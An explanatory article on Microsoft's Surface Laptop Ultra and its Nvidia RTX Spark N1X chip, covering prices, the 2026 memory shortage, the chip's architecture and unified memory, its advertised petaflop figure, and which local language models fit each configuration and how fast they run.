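# The Surface Laptop Ultra and its Nvidia RTX Spark N1X chip

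## The laptop, its launch and its price

The Surface Laptop Ultra is a 15-inch Windows laptop that Microsoft launched in October 2026, at US prices from $2,599.99 to $5,899.99. It is the top model in Surface, Microsoft's own line of computers. Its main processor, the RTX Spark N1X, comes from Nvidia, the company whose chips fill most AI data centers. The most expensive version has 128 gigabytes (GB) of memory, compared with 16 or 32 GB in an ordinary laptop. Microsoft markets this combination of chip and memory largely as a way to run large AI models on the laptop itself instead of renting them over the internet.

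The Surface Laptop Ultra is a well-equipped laptop for professionals. Gizchina's *Microsoft Surface Laptop Ultra Is Here With 128GB RAM and RTX Spark* (2026) describes it as under 18 mm thick and less than 4.5 pounds (about 2 kg), with a very bright touchscreen and more ports than most thin laptops: USB-C, HDMI, USB-A, a full-size SD card reader and a headphone jack. The charging cable attaches magnetically to a USB-C port that also carries data and video.

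Microsoft's *Introducing Surface Laptop Ultra* (2026) dedicates the machine to "world makers", meaning creators, software developers and people who build AI systems. Microsoft's product page recommends the Ultra to people who regularly do software development, local AI, video editing, 3D work, engineering or gaming, and the cheaper Surface Laptop to those who mostly browse, stream and use office programs. The Ultra also has a desktop counterpart, the Surface RTX Spark Dev Box. Microsoft's *Building the next generation of devices for developers* (2026) presents the laptop as suited to demanding work on the move and the desktop to long-running AI jobs.

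### The vocabulary of local AI

A computer's CPU, or central processing unit, runs the operating system and most ordinary programs. It has relatively few cores (independent calculating units), each able to work quickly through a varied list of instructions. A GPU, or graphics processing unit, has thousands of simpler cores that do the same arithmetic on many numbers at once. Engineers designed GPUs to draw images, but AI uses the same kind of arithmetic, which is how Nvidia, a maker of graphics chips, came to dominate AI hardware. The N1X combines a CPU and a GPU that share one pool of memory.

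In AI, a model is a program that has learned its behavior from data instead of following rules that a programmer wrote. A language model, such as the one behind ChatGPT, reads and writes text in tokens, which are often words or parts of words. A model stores what it has learned in its parameters, which are numbers that training adjusts little by little until the output is good. A "120B" model has 120 billion parameters. More parameters generally make a model more capable, but they also make it bigger. The computer has to keep them in memory while the model runs, so a laptop's memory limits which models it can run.

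Most people use AI in the cloud, where the model runs on a company's computers in a data center. Local AI runs on the user's own device. The user needs the model's parameters to do this, and OpenAI and Anthropic don't release those of their strongest models. Local AI therefore depends mainly on open-weight models, whose developers publish the parameters for anyone to download. An agent is an AI program that carries out a task in several steps, with tools such as files, a web browser or a code editor. It uses far more tokens than a chat does, so it costs more if the cloud provider charges by the token.

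### An Nvidia processor in a Surface, again

The Surface Book of 2015 and several later Surface models paired an Nvidia GPU with an Intel CPU. In the Ultra, Nvidia also supplies the main processor, an arrangement Microsoft last used in its first years of making computers.

That earlier attempt was the Surface RT, a $499 tablet from 2012 with an Nvidia chip. It sold so poorly that Microsoft wrote off $900 million. Hollister's *This is the Microsoft Surface Laptop Ultra with Nvidia RTX Spark* opens with that loss. Microsoft ended the experiment after the Surface 2, a 2013 successor with another Nvidia chip.

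Much of the Surface RT's trouble was software. It had an Arm CPU, a type then common mainly in phones, which understands different instructions from Intel and AMD CPUs. Its version of Windows could not run the programs that people already owned. The Ultra also has an Arm CPU, but Windows now includes an emulator, Prism, that runs most older programs on Arm chips. Since 2024, Microsoft has also sold its mainstream Surface laptops with Arm processors from another supplier, Qualcomm. So the $900 million is probably weaker evidence against the Ultra than it seems. The two products also have different markets. The Surface RT was a cheap device for the general public that could not do what people wanted, while Microsoft is betting that a much smaller group will pay a great deal for the Ultra's Nvidia GPU and large memory.

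### From Computex to the first shipments

Microsoft revealed the laptop on May 31, 2026, US time (June 1 in Taipei). A few hours earlier, Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, had presented the RTX Spark chips in his keynote at the Computex trade fair in Taipei, according to The Free Press Journal's *Microsoft Surface Laptop Ultra With Nvidia's RTX Spark Chip Launched* (2026). Microsoft gave no price and no date beyond "later this year". In *Microsoft announces the Surface Laptop Ultra powered by NVIDIA RTX SPARK* (2026), Windows Latest expected an "ultra-premium" price, partly because of a global memory shortage.

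Microsoft announced the price four months later, on October 7, at an event in San Francisco. Huang shared the stage with Satya Nadella, Microsoft's chief executive, and Pavan Davuluri, who runs its Windows and devices business. Huang told the audience, "We've reinvented the personal computer completely" (Tom's Hardware, *Microsoft and Nvidia launch Surface Laptop Ultra with RTX Spark*). Photographs in Microsoft's *Windows and Surface October 2026 news* (2026) show Sriram Krishnan, a former White House adviser on AI policy, on stage with the two chief executives. Microsoft also presented new Windows features for AI agents at the event.

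Preorders opened that day, and the announced date for the first shipments was October 16. Bowden (2026), in *Microsoft finally confirms Surface Laptop Ultra pricing and release date*, wrote only that Microsoft expected shipments to begin then.

The 128 GB model sold out on Microsoft's US store soon after preorders opened, while the others stayed available. Wilson cautions in *Top‑spec Surface Laptop Ultra goes out of stock during pre‑orders* that this does not necessarily show a rush of demand for local AI, since Microsoft has disclosed neither production nor sales numbers and the first batch may have been small.

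### Configurations and prices

Every Ultra has the same screen, ports and case. Buyers choose the memory, the storage and either the full chip, with 20 CPU cores, or a reduced version with 18 CPU cores and a smaller GPU. *Microsoft Surface Laptop Ultra NVIDIA RTX Spark*, a listing by the Malaysian reseller Emarque, has eight combinations, which fit the range of memory and storage on Microsoft's US product page. The five US prices below come from Gizchina and from Windows Central's *I looked at every Surface Laptop Ultra configuration*. The Windows editions are the ones Microsoft gives for each memory size.

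| Chip version | Memory | Storage | Windows 11 edition | US price |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 18-core | 24 GB | 512 GB | Home | $2,599.99 |
| 18-core | 24 GB | 1 TB | Home | $2,999.99 |
| 18-core | 32 GB | 1 TB | Pro | $3,299.99 |
| 20-core | 32 GB | 1 TB | Pro | $3,699.99 |
| 20-core | 48 GB | 1 TB | Pro | – |
| 20-core | 64 GB | 1 TB | Pro | – |
| 20-core | 64 GB | 2 TB | Pro | – |
| 20-core | 128 GB | 1 TB | Pro | $5,899.99 |

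The chip in one row is inferred, because Gizchina lists a 32 GB model at $3,299.99 without naming its chip. Windows Central prices the 20-core laptop with the same memory and storage at $3,699.99, so the cheaper model must have the 18-core chip. Emarque also offers the 18-core chip with 32 GB of memory.

Microsoft says on its product page that the laptop starts at $2,599.99 and can work with models of up to 120 billion parameters, but the $2,599.99 version doesn't have enough memory for a model that large. Even at four bits (half a byte) per parameter, a 120B model takes up 60 GB before it processes any text, and that version has 24 GB of memory in total. Owners can replace the storage drive later but not the memory, so anyone who wants to run the biggest models has to pay for enough memory when they buy the laptop.

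The price list shows fairly exactly what they pay for. The step from the cheapest model to the dearest is $3,300, and it breaks down like this:

- $400 for another 512 GB of storage
- $300 to go from 24 to 32 GB of memory, which also brings the Pro edition of Windows
- $400 for the full chip
- $2,200 to go from 32 to 128 GB of memory

Memory thus accounts for about $2,500, or three quarters of the increase. Even if the Windows edition accounted for all $300 of the second step, memory's share would be two thirds. The better processor adds no more to the price than the extra storage does, although it gets most of the attention in the marketing.

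### The memory shortage

Memory was expensive throughout 2026 for every kind of computer. Samsung, SK Hynix and Micron make nearly all of the world's working memory (RAM), and they have shifted much of their capacity to the kinds that AI data centers buy. This leaves less memory for laptops and phones, and makes it more expensive. The boom in cloud AI has therefore raised the price of the Surface Laptop Ultra, which Microsoft markets as a way to depend less on the cloud.

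Memory costs had already pushed up prices across the rest of the Surface line before the Ultra arrived. In June 2026 Microsoft released the Surface Laptop 8 at $1,599 and the Surface Pro 12, a tablet with a detachable keyboard, at $1,499. Yanko Design's *Microsoft Just Raised Surface Prices $500* ranks them among the most expensive consumer Surface devices so far. Tom's Guide's *Latest Microsoft Surface devices are more expensive* notes that both lines started at $999 in 2024. Memory explains only part of the increase, because the new models also have faster chips and more storage.

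The smaller 13-inch Surface Laptop gives a cleaner comparison because its hardware stayed the same. Microsoft introduced it in May 2025 at $899 with 16 GB of memory. Thurrott's *Microsoft Now Sells Cheaper ARM Surface Pro and Surface Laptop Models* (2026) lists that laptop at $1,149.99 and a new 8 GB version at $949.99, about $50 more than the 16 GB model cost at launch.

Microsoft had not sold a new Surface with less than 16 GB of memory since 2024, when it introduced the Copilot+ PC label for computers that can run the AI features in Windows locally. Because of the shortage, it brought back 8 GB models, which do not qualify for the label. Its cheapest laptops therefore lack local AI features in the same year that it launched the Ultra, its most ambitious laptop for local AI. Windows Central's *Microsoft forced to bring back Surface Laptop with 8GB RAM* describes the return to 8 GB as a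 desperate attempt to lower the starting price, after the 16 GB version of the 2026 midrange laptop had reached $1,499 for business customers.

Microsoft has not published what it pays for memory, but what it charges customers for extra memory gives some indication of how much the shortage added to the Ultra's price. The table below compares the Ultra with Microsoft's prices for the 15-inch Surface Laptop in late 2025 and the prices in Thurrott's 2026 list. Each row keeps the storage and the chip constant.

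| Laptop | Memory step | Extra price | Per extra GB |
|---|---|---|---|
| Surface Laptop 15-inch, late 2025 | 16 to 32 GB | $400 | $25.00 |
| Surface Laptop 15-inch, late 2025 | 32 to 64 GB | $400 | $12.50 |
| Surface Laptop 13-inch, 2026 | 8 to 16 GB | $200 | $25.00 |
| Surface Laptop Ultra | 24 to 32 GB | $300 | $37.50 |
| Surface Laptop Ultra | 32 to 128 GB | $2,200 | $22.92 |

The closest match for the Ultra's memory upgrade from 32 to 128 GB is the late-2025 upgrade from 32 to 64 GB, since both start from the same amount. The Ultra's upgrade costs nearly twice as much per gigabyte. At the 2025 rate, the extra 96 GB would have cost $1,200, so roughly $1,000 of the top model's price reflects the increased cost of memory upgrades.

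That is a rough figure, and it would be wrong to attribute all of it to the shortage. Retail prices include Microsoft's margin, and computer makers have long charged professionals high prices for the top configuration. Upgrading from 512 GB to 1 TB of storage also became more expensive, rising from $200 on the 2025 laptop to $400 on the Ultra, though the Ultra's drive may be faster. Prices have clearly risen, but it is unclear how much of the increase comes from the shortage and how much from margin.

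### The offer to MacBook owners

Under the slogan "Break up with your MacBook", Microsoft offered up to $1,000 to customers who traded in an old computer and bought an Ultra between October 7 and November 23, 2026. Apple's MacBook Pro is a sensible target, since many of the Ultra's intended buyers already own one and Microsoft's advertising compares the Ultra with it.

The trade-in offer applied only to purchases from Microsoft's online store in the United States and Canada. The old computer had to work fully, hold a charge and come with its original charger, and the customer had to mail it in within 15 days of completing the online trade-in. An outside company, Teladvance, then inspected it and decided what it was worth. The amount also depended on which Ultra the customer bought, and $1,000 was the maximum. That is less than half of the $2,200 that Microsoft charges for going from 32 to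 128 GB of memory.

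## Inside the RTX Spark N1X chip

In most laptops with a powerful GPU, the CPU and GPU have separate memory. The N1X's CPU and GPU share one pool of memory, so the GPU can work with far more data than a graphics card of similar power could hold.

The N1X consists of two pieces of silicon, called dies, in one package. One die holds Nvidia's GPU, and the other holds the CPU and the connections to the rest of the computer, according to HotHardware's *NVIDIA Officially Enters PC Market* (2026). MediaTek, a Taiwanese company best known for phone chips, designed the CPU die. The contract chipmaker TSMC manufactures the N1X with a 3-nanometer process, according to ServeTheHome's *NVIDA Introduces RTX Spark* (2026).

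Nvidia publishes the core counts, maximum memory and power range of two N1X versions, but not their clock speeds or memory bandwidth. Much of the finer detail comes from the GB10, a nearly identical chip in Nvidia's DGX Spark, a small Linux desktop for AI developers.

| | Full N1X | Reduced N1X | GB10 (DGX Spark) |
|---|---|---|---|
| CPU cores | 20 | 18 | 20 |
| GPU cores | 6,144 | 5,120 | 6,144 |
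| Maximum memory | 128 GB | 64 GB | 128 GB |
| Memory bandwidth | up to 300 GB/s | – | 273 GB/s |
| Power in a laptop | 45–80 W | 45–80 W | – |
| Power in a desktop | 140 W | – | 140 W |

The cheapest Ultras have a reduced version of the N1X, with a tenth fewer CPU cores and a sixth fewer GPU cores. Nvidia also plans a smaller RTX Spark chip, which ServeTheHome says will have about 40% of the N1X's advertised AI performance.

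### The CPU

Nvidia calls the CPU "Grace", a name it also uses for its data center processors, but the cores are different. The full N1X has ten Cortex-X925 and ten Cortex-A725 cores, both designed by the British company Arm. The X925 is faster and suits work that has to happen in sequence while the user waits. The A725 is smaller and uses less energy, so it suits background jobs and tasks that divide into many parts. Both types run the same programs, and Windows assigns work to them.

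HotHardware gives a peak clock speed of 4.1 GHz for the N1X. Chips and Cheese's *Inside Nvidia GB10's Memory Subsystem, from the CPU Side* reports that the GB10's fast cores reached 3.9 or 4.0 GHz and its efficient cores 2.8 GHz. Each fast core also has 2 MB of its own cache, a small, very fast memory on the chip that saves trips to the main memory, while each efficient core has 512 KB. The cores form two groups of ten, with five of each type. One group shares a further 16 MB of cache and the other only 8 MB, so two cores of the same type can perform a little differently. Chips and Cheese suspects that the designers made the second cache smaller to save space.

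It is debatable how much of this CPU is new. MediaTek's *NVIDIA RTX Spark* calls it custom, while Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia DGX Spark review* describes the GB10's cores as off-the-shelf Arm designs. Both may be fair, since a company can license a standard core and still design its own physical layout. An analysis of the die by the YouTube channel Geekerwan, reported in Sohail's *RTX Spark Features Altered Cortex-X925 Cores*, suggests this happened here. Geekerwan found that the X925 cores are smaller than those in an earlier MediaTek phone chip and have the power wiring of a newer one. The channel suspects these changes were meant to let the cores hold high clock speeds for longer.

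### The GPU, the NPU and the power they share

The GPU is from Nvidia's Blackwell generation, which also includes the GeForce RTX 50 graphics cards. It has 6,144 cores, the same number as the desktop RTX 5070. Each core can do one multiplication and one addition per clock cycle. HMC-Tech's *NVIDIA GB10 vs NVIDIA GeForce RTX 5070 Full Specs* lists the GB10's GPU at 2.52 GHz, which works out to about 31 trillion operations per second on 32-bit numbers, practically the same as the RTX 5070.

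AI programs do most of their computation on another part of the GPU, the tensor cores. A language model spends most of its time multiplying long rows of inputs by parameters and adding up the results. An ordinary GPU core does this one pair of numbers at a time, while a tensor core processes a small block of them in one step. Tensor cores also accept shorter number formats, and the shorter the format, the more numbers they can process per second.

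The N1X also has an NPU, a separate low-power processor for small AI tasks, although Nvidia leaves it out of its specification table. According to Engadget's *NVIDIA's RTX Spark is an AI "superchip" that will power Windows laptops*, it meets Microsoft's Copilot+ PC requirement of 40 trillion operations per second (TOPS). An NPU is useful for features that run for hours, such as live captions, because it drains the battery less than the GPU. The NPU contributes little to running large models. Even on 8-bit numbers, the GPU's theoretical speed is about six times the Copilot+ minimum, and Nvidia told Engadget that it mainly promotes the GPU's tensor cores for AI.

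These parts all share one power budget, which Nvidia sets at 45 to 80 watts in laptops, so the CPU gets less power when the GPU is working hard. Sohail gives 110 watts for the Surface but cites no source, so Nvidia's range is the safer guide to the chip itself.

In 2025, heise online's *Nvidia publishes details of the powerful GB10 combination processor* reported that the chip's two dies need separate power circuits. Laptop makers had to build each circuit for the full 80 watts, even though the dies would rarely need that much at once. This adds cost and takes up room in a thin case.

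### How unified memory works

The benefit of unified memory is easiest to see by following one block of a model's parameters through two computers.

In a desktop PC with an RTX 5070, a program first loads the block from the drive into main memory, next to the CPU. The graphics card has its own 12 GB of memory, and its GPU works fastest on data stored there. So the program copies the block across PCI Express, the standard connection for expansion cards, which carries about 64 GB/s in each direction. Both memories now hold a copy of the block, and any result the CPU needs has to travel back over the same connection.

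In the N1X, the program loads the block into the shared memory, where it stays. When the GPU needs the block, it sends a request over NVLink-C2C, the link between the dies, to the memory controllers on MediaTek's die. The data return over the same link to the GPU's 24 MB cache and then go to the tensor cores. Heise online describes this route for the GB10. The CPU can read the result where the GPU wrote it, so neither processor needs a separate copy.

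Avoiding the copy saves some time, but the larger gain is in capacity. Suppose the GPU has to read 10 GB of parameters once. The RTX 5070 can hold all of them and reads its own memory at 672 GB/s, so it needs at least 15 milliseconds. The N1X reads at 300 GB/s and needs at least 33. With 40 GB of parameters, at least 28 GB don't fit in the RTX 5070's memory, and fetching them over PCI Express takes about 440 milliseconds. The N1X reads the whole 40 GB in about 133 milliseconds, which makes it about three times as fast.

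The CPU and GPU compete for access to the memory they share, even when there is plenty of it. On the GB10, Chips and Cheese found that a CPU core waited 113 nanoseconds for data from memory when the chip was otherwise idle, and more than 351 nanoseconds when the GPU was reading 231 GB/s. A demanding AI job can therefore slow down other programs on the laptop, including those that don't use the GPU.

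Microsoft notes in the fine print of its *Surface Laptop Ultra* page that the GPU can address less than the full 128 GB of memory, and that the limit depends on the configuration and workload. Windows and other programs need memory too.

How much users benefit from shared memory depends on the software. Heise online pointed out in 2025 that Windows 11, unlike Linux, did not yet support true unified memory. On AMD's Strix Halo, a rival chip with shared memory, Windows gave the CPU and GPU separate regions of the same memory, and programs still had to copy data between them. HotHardware's *NVIDIA DGX Spark Review* describes dividing an HP laptop's memory by hand in its firmware settings, which the Linux-based DGX Spark did not require.

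Microsoft has since changed Windows. Windows Central (2026) reports that the Ultra moves memory between the CPU and the GPU as needed, and that Windows can now allocate shared memory in larger blocks, which helps with heavy workloads. This removes the fixed split, but some existing programs may still make copies because they were written for a separate graphics card. Nvidia announced at Computex that Adobe is building a new video pipeline for its editing program Premiere to use the shared memory.

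### The memory bandwidth, and a common mix-up

The N1X's memory bandwidth is up to 300 GB/s. This figure comes from MediaTek, which designed the memory controller, and PCGamesN's *Nvidia RTX Spark Superchip could change the gaming PC landscape forever* gives the same number. Some sources publish an incorrect figure that differs by a factor of two.

MediaTek's bandwidth figure also agrees with a calculation from the memory's specifications. Bandwidth is the amount of data in one transfer multiplied by the number of transfers per second. The GB10's connection to its memory is 256 bits wide, so it moves 32 bytes at a time, and the nearly identical N1X probably has the same width. The memory is LPDDR5X, a low-power type common in phones and thin laptops. Wccftech lists the GB10's top memory speed as 9,400 million transfers per second, which gives 301 GB/s. The DGX Spark runs its memory at 8,533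 million transfers per second, according to Chips and Cheese, which gives the 273 GB/s in Nvidia's specification. Faster memory alone would explain the N1X's advantage of about 10% over the DGX Spark. However, MediaTek's figure is a maximum, and Microsoft has not published a bandwidth figure for the Ultra.

The larger figure, 600 GB/s, is the bandwidth of NVLink-C2C, the link between the CPU die and the GPU die. Notebookcheck and Wccftech's launch report both gave it as the N1X's memory bandwidth. Nvidia's Hot Chips slides on the GB10 (2025) describe the 600 GB/s as an aggregate, meaning the total for both directions. If the two directions are equally fast, the GPU can receive about 300 GB/s, which matches what the memory can deliver, so the link does not limit memory bandwidth.

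The mix-up makes the chip's memory bandwidth look much higher than it is. A bandwidth of 600 GB/s would be close to the RTX 5070's 672 GB/s, but the N1X has less than half the RTX 5070's bandwidth. This particularly limits how fast it can generate text, because a language model has to read its parameters from memory again for each new token.

The gap comes from the choice of memory. The RTX 5070 uses GDDR7, which is much faster than LPDDR5X but uses more power, and the card has only 12 GB of it. Tom's Hardware notes that the GB10's GPU also has half as much cache as the RTX 5070, 24 MB compared with 48 MB. Another 16 MB cache shared by the whole chip may partly make up for this.

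### What "1 petaflop" means

At Computex, Nvidia advertised "up to 1 petaflop of AI compute" for the RTX Spark. A petaflop is a quadrillion (a million billion) calculations per second. Nvidia's specification gives this figure for FP4, a format with four bits per number. Supercomputer rankings count calculations on 64-bit numbers, so the figure is not directly comparable to the petaflop that a supercomputer first passed in 2008.

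The petaflop figure also depends on sparsity, which Microsoft mentions in a fine-print note to its claim that the Ultra can run models of up to 120 billion parameters: "Based on theoretical FP4 TOPS using the sparsity feature." The note does not name the petaflop figure, but Tom's Hardware attaches the same two conditions, FP4 and sparsity, to the GB10's identical figure and concludes that it "is mostly marketing".

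The FP4 condition is the more reasonable of the two. Four bits can represent only 16 values, so developers store an extra scaling factor for each small group of parameters to limit the loss of accuracy. Many people who run large models at home already use about four bits per parameter to save memory. But to reach the FP4 speed, the software also has to do the calculation in FP4, and some programs convert the parameters to 16 bits first.

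Sparsity is harder to justify. Many of a model's parameters are close to zero, and a developer can set some of them to exactly zero without much harm. Multiplying by zero adds nothing to the result, so the hardware can skip those multiplications. Nvidia's tensor cores can skip them only if the zeros follow a fixed pattern, which is why the technique is called structured sparsity. In the basic version, at least two of every four neighboring parameters must be zero.

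If four parameters are 0.5, 0, −1 and 0, and their inputs are 3, 7, 2 and 9, the full calculation is 0.5 × 3 + 0 × 7 − 1 × 2 + 0 × 9, which equals −0.5. With structured sparsity, the computer stores only 0.5, −1 and their positions. The tensor core selects the matching inputs, 3 and 2, and gets the same answer with two multiplications instead of four, although the advertised figure includes all four. The exact grouping varies with the number format, but half the parameters must always be zero.

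Ordinary models do not have this sparsity pattern. To create it, a developer has to remove half the parameters and then usually train the model further to recover lost accuracy. Few open-weight models come in this form, so the figure without sparsity is the relevant one for nearly everything an Ultra owner is likely to download.

The remaining figures can be calculated. Leaving out sparsity halves the speed, and so does each doubling of the number of bits per value. The reduced N1X has five sixths of the GPU cores, so at the same clock speed it has five sixths of the performance. All figures below are theoretical peaks in teraflops, or trillions of calculations per second.

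| Number format | Full N1X, with sparsity | Full N1X, without | Reduced N1X, without |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4-bit | 1,000 | 500 | 417 |
| 8-bit | 500 | 250 | 208 |
| 16-bit | 250 | 125 | 104 |

HMC-Tech's figures for the GB10 are almost the same: 993 teraflops at four bits with sparsity, 496 without it, and 248 at eight bits. A tensor core keeps a running total as it adds up its products, and the 248 figure applies when this total is kept in 16 bits. With a more accurate 32-bit total, the 8-bit figure drops to 124. If a 32-bit total also halves the speed for 16-bit inputs, they run at about 62 teraflops, a sixteenth of the advertised petaflop.

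Memory bandwidth keeps many tasks from reaching even 500 teraflops. At 300 GB/s, a program would have to do almost 1,700 calculations with each byte it reads to keep the tensor cores busy at that rate. A chatbot running in FP4 for one user does about four. Generating images and video takes far more calculations per byte, so it benefits more from the tensor cores.

The petaflop also does little to set the N1X apart. By HMC-Tech's figures, the RTX 5070, a midrange gaming card, reaches 988 teraflops under the same conditions, though it lacks enough memory to hold a large model.

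### How far GB10 results apply to the laptop

The N1X and the GB10 are probably the same chip, or very nearly. They match in the number and type of CPU cores, the size of the GPU and the manufacturing process. In June 2026, ServeTheHome could not tell whether the N1X was a new chip or a GB10 under another name. By October, Tom's Hardware's *We test the RTX Spark Superchip in Microsoft's Surface Laptop Ultra* called the laptop's chip the GB10.

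Developers have been testing the related DGX Spark since 2025, far longer than anyone has had an Ultra, so their results are useful for judging the Ultra. How well they apply depends on what limited the speed in each test.

An Ultra with the full chip should perform about as well as the DGX Spark on tasks limited by memory bandwidth, which usually include generating text with a language model. It could be up to 10% faster if Microsoft runs the memory at MediaTek's maximum speed. The laptop should be slower on tasks limited by calculation, such as processing a long document or generating a video, because its chip gets at most 80 watts, 57% of the 140 that the GB10 can use. The loss in speed should be smaller than the loss in power, since chips do more work per watt at lower clock speeds. There may be hardly any difference on short tasks, because a laptop can often exceed its sustained power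 for a few seconds before it heats up.

The DGX Spark also runs Linux, so its results do not reflect the memory Windows uses or the differences between Windows and Linux drivers. Its fast network chip, the ConnectX-7, lets owners join two machines to run a larger model. RTX Spark computers lack this chip, as users point out in *DGX Spark vs RTX Spark*, a thread on Nvidia's developer forum, so results from paired machines do not apply to the Ultra.

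The DGX Spark is a poor guide to what the 18-core Ultras can do. The Ultras have fewer GPU cores, and with 24 or 32 GB of memory they cannot load many of the models people buy a DGX Spark to run.

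## How large a language model it can hold, and how fast it runs

Microsoft advertises the Surface Laptop Ultra for AI agents "powered by models up to 120B parameters". At the RTX Spark launch, the figure given was more than 120 billion. Neither figure was accompanied by how fast a model that size would run.

An Ultra with 128 GB of memory should run a 120-billion-parameter mixture-of-experts model, which uses only a small part of its parameters for each token, at a comfortable pace. A model of the same size that uses all its parameters for every token would generate text more slowly than most people read. Versions of the laptop with 64 GB or less don't have enough memory for either model.

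### Parameters, bits and gigabytes

The memory that a model's parameters need is easy to calculate:

memory in GB = billions of parameters × bits per parameter ÷ 8

A model with 120 billion parameters takes up 240 GB at 16 bits, 120 GB at 8 bits and 60 GB at 4 bits. Most developers train their models with 16-bit numbers, so the original version of a typical 120B model needs nearly twice the memory of the largest Ultra. An 8-bit version would leave about 8 GB for Windows, all other programs and the model's own working memory, so in practice the laptop can only run a 120B model at 4 bits.

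Quantization stores a model's parameters in fewer bits. At four bits, the software rounds each parameter to one of 16 levels, using a scaling factor shared by its group. If the factor is 0.1, a parameter of 0.33 becomes level 3, which the computer later reads as 0.3. Storing a 16-bit factor for every 32 parameters adds half a bit per parameter, so a "4-bit" model uses about 4.5 bits per parameter. Q4_K_M, a popular format for home use, keeps some of the more sensitive parameters at higher precision and uses nearly 5.

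Rounding reduces accuracy somewhat. Nvidia, which sells the hardware, puts the loss at under 1% for its 4-bit format, NVFP4, compared with an 8-bit format, though the loss varies with the model and the task. Nvidia also says that NVFP4 reduces memory use by about 40%, which is consistent with going from 8 bits per value to roughly 4.5.

OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b, the model closest to Microsoft's claim, avoids this problem. OpenAI trained it with most of its parameters already in a 4-bit format, so there is no 16-bit original that would be more accurate. It has 117 billion parameters and takes up 65 GB, according to *NVIDIA DGX Spark vs Mac Studio vs RTX-4080*. It was released in August 2025 and is old by late 2026, but developers have tested it on many machines.

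A model also needs working memory that grows with the length of the text. For each token so far, every attention layer (a part of the model that relates a token to earlier ones) keeps two lists of numbers, a key and a value, to avoid calculating them again. Together these lists form the KV cache. Its size per token is:

bytes per token = 2 × attention layers × numbers per list × bytes per number

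Qwen3-Coder 30B, a programming model from the Chinese company Alibaba, has 48 such layers with 512 numbers in each list, and each number normally takes 2 bytes. That comes to 98,304 bytes per token, or about 10 GB for a text of 102,400 tokens.

The formula agrees well with a measurement on the Ultra. Wiggers (2026), in *Qwen3-Coder 30B on a Surface Laptop Ultra*, loaded this model with a cache of exactly that length on a 64 GB laptop. The model and cache together took up 26.7 GiB (28.7 GB). Subtracting the cache leaves 18.6 GB for 30.5 billion parameters, or 4.9 bits each, which is about right for the Q4_K_M format that Wiggers used.

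### Which models fit in which laptop

The GPU cannot use all of the laptop's memory, and Microsoft gives no figure for the limit. On the laptop Wiggers tested, Windows set aside 31,232 MiB for the GPU, about half of the 64 GB. Qwen3-Coder and its long cache nearly filled that share.

This seems to conflict with Windows Central's report that the Ultra moves memory between the CPU and GPU as needed. Perhaps the GPU can use some of the other half once its own is full. If the 128 GB laptop set aside the same proportion, the GPU would get about 65 GB. That is almost exactly the size of gpt-oss-120b's parameters and leaves no room for a cache, so Microsoft's 120B claim requires Windows to give the GPU more than half of the memory.

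Linux is less restrictive. Dell sells a desktop with 64 GB of memory and the GB10, a near-twin of the N1X. The technology site StorageReview found that 58.8 GB of that memory was usable, according to Voltgrid News' *Qwen3.8 27B Under $6,000* (2026).

The table below therefore gives two estimates for each Ultra. The cautious one uses the split Wiggers found. The generous one leaves 8 GB for Windows and other programs, the total memory in Microsoft's cheapest Surface laptops. Model sizes are for 4.9 bits per parameter, except for the two gpt-oss models, which use their own 4-bit format.

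| Laptop | GPU share, cautious | Largest models that fit | GPU share, generous | Largest models that fit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 24 GB | 12 GB | Qwen3 14B (9 GB) | 16 GB | gpt-oss-20b (14 GB) |
| 32 GB | 16 GB | gpt-oss-20b | 24 GB | Qwen3.8 27B (17 GB), Qwen3-Coder 30B (19 GB) |
| 48 GB | 25 GB | Qwen3.8 27B, Qwen3-Coder 30B | 40 GB | The same two, with long texts |
| 64 GB | 33 GB | The same two, with long texts | 56 GB | Llama 3.3 70B (43 GB), Qwen3-Coder-Next 80B (49 GB) |
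| 128 GB | 65 GB | Llama 3.3 70B, Qwen3-Coder-Next 80B | 120 GB | gpt-oss-120b (65 GB) |

Google's Gemma 4 26B needs about 16 GB and is similar in size to the two Qwen models. Qwen3.8 27B is one of the newest models in the table, while Meta's Llama 3.3 dates from 2024.

Even the 24 GB laptop can run small language models, though the largest that fits is only about a sixth of the advertised size. *Microsoft Surface Laptop Ultra Review* (Barr, 2026) therefore slightly overstates the importance of configuration when it says that the choice will determine whether a buyer can use local AI at all.

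Some models are too large even for the 128 GB laptop. Alibaba's Qwen3 235B uses more than 120 GB even at four bits, and Nvidia had to connect two DGX Sparks to run it. The Ultra lacks the network chip needed to connect two machines this way.

A model that is slightly too big may still run, because programs such as Ollama can leave part of the work to the CPU. This is slow on a desktop. *NVIDIA DGX Spark vs Mac Studio vs RTX-4080* reports that gpt-oss-120b ran at 12 tokens per second on a computer with an RTX 4080, where 78% of the model did not fit in the graphics card's memory and was left to the CPU, compared with 41 on the DGX Spark. The slowdown should be smaller on the Ultra because its CPU reads from the same fast memory as its GPU, though the CPU calculates much more slowly than the GPU.

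### Reading a prompt and writing an answer

A language model works in two stages, and the hardware limits each in a different way. During prompt processing, the model reads the user's input and fills the KV cache. Computing power limits this stage because the model does large calculations for every input token (Willison, 2025, *NVIDIA DGX Spark + Apple Mac Studio = 4x Faster LLM Inference*). The user waits for this stage to finish before seeing the first word. During generation, the model writes its answer one token at a time.

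The difference comes from how often the GPU can reuse the parameters it reads from memory. When the input has 2,000 tokens, the GPU can fetch a block of parameters once and apply it to all 2,000. When the model is writing, the GPU has only one new token to process, so it does one multiplication and one addition with each parameter in the block before moving on to the next block. It cannot start on the next token early, because that token depends on the current one.

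According to Nvidia, the DGX Spark running Llama 3.1 8B read a prompt at 10,257 tokens per second and wrote at 39. Each token takes two calculations per parameter, so the chip did about 164 trillion calculations per second while reading and less than 1 trillion while writing. The reading rate is a third of the chip's theoretical FP4 speed without sparsity.

EXO Labs took advantage of this by connecting a DGX Spark to an Apple Mac Studio, a desktop with much faster memory. The DGX Spark processed the prompt and the Mac generated the answer. According to Willison, the pair ran an 8B model 2.8 times as fast with an 8,192-token prompt.

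### The bandwidth ceiling

Because the GPU has to read the parameters again for every token, memory bandwidth sets a maximum for generation speed:

maximum tokens per second = memory bandwidth ÷ bytes read per token

A dense model activates all its parameters for each token, according to Tom's Hardware, so a dense 120B model at four bits has to read 60 GB per token. That limits it to about 4.5 tokens per second at the DGX Spark's memory bandwidth of 273 GB/s, and 5 at the N1X's 300 GB/s. Software that generates one token at a time can't exceed these limits without shrinking the model further. Llama 3.3 70B, which is also dense, can reach at most about 7 tokens per second on the Ultra.

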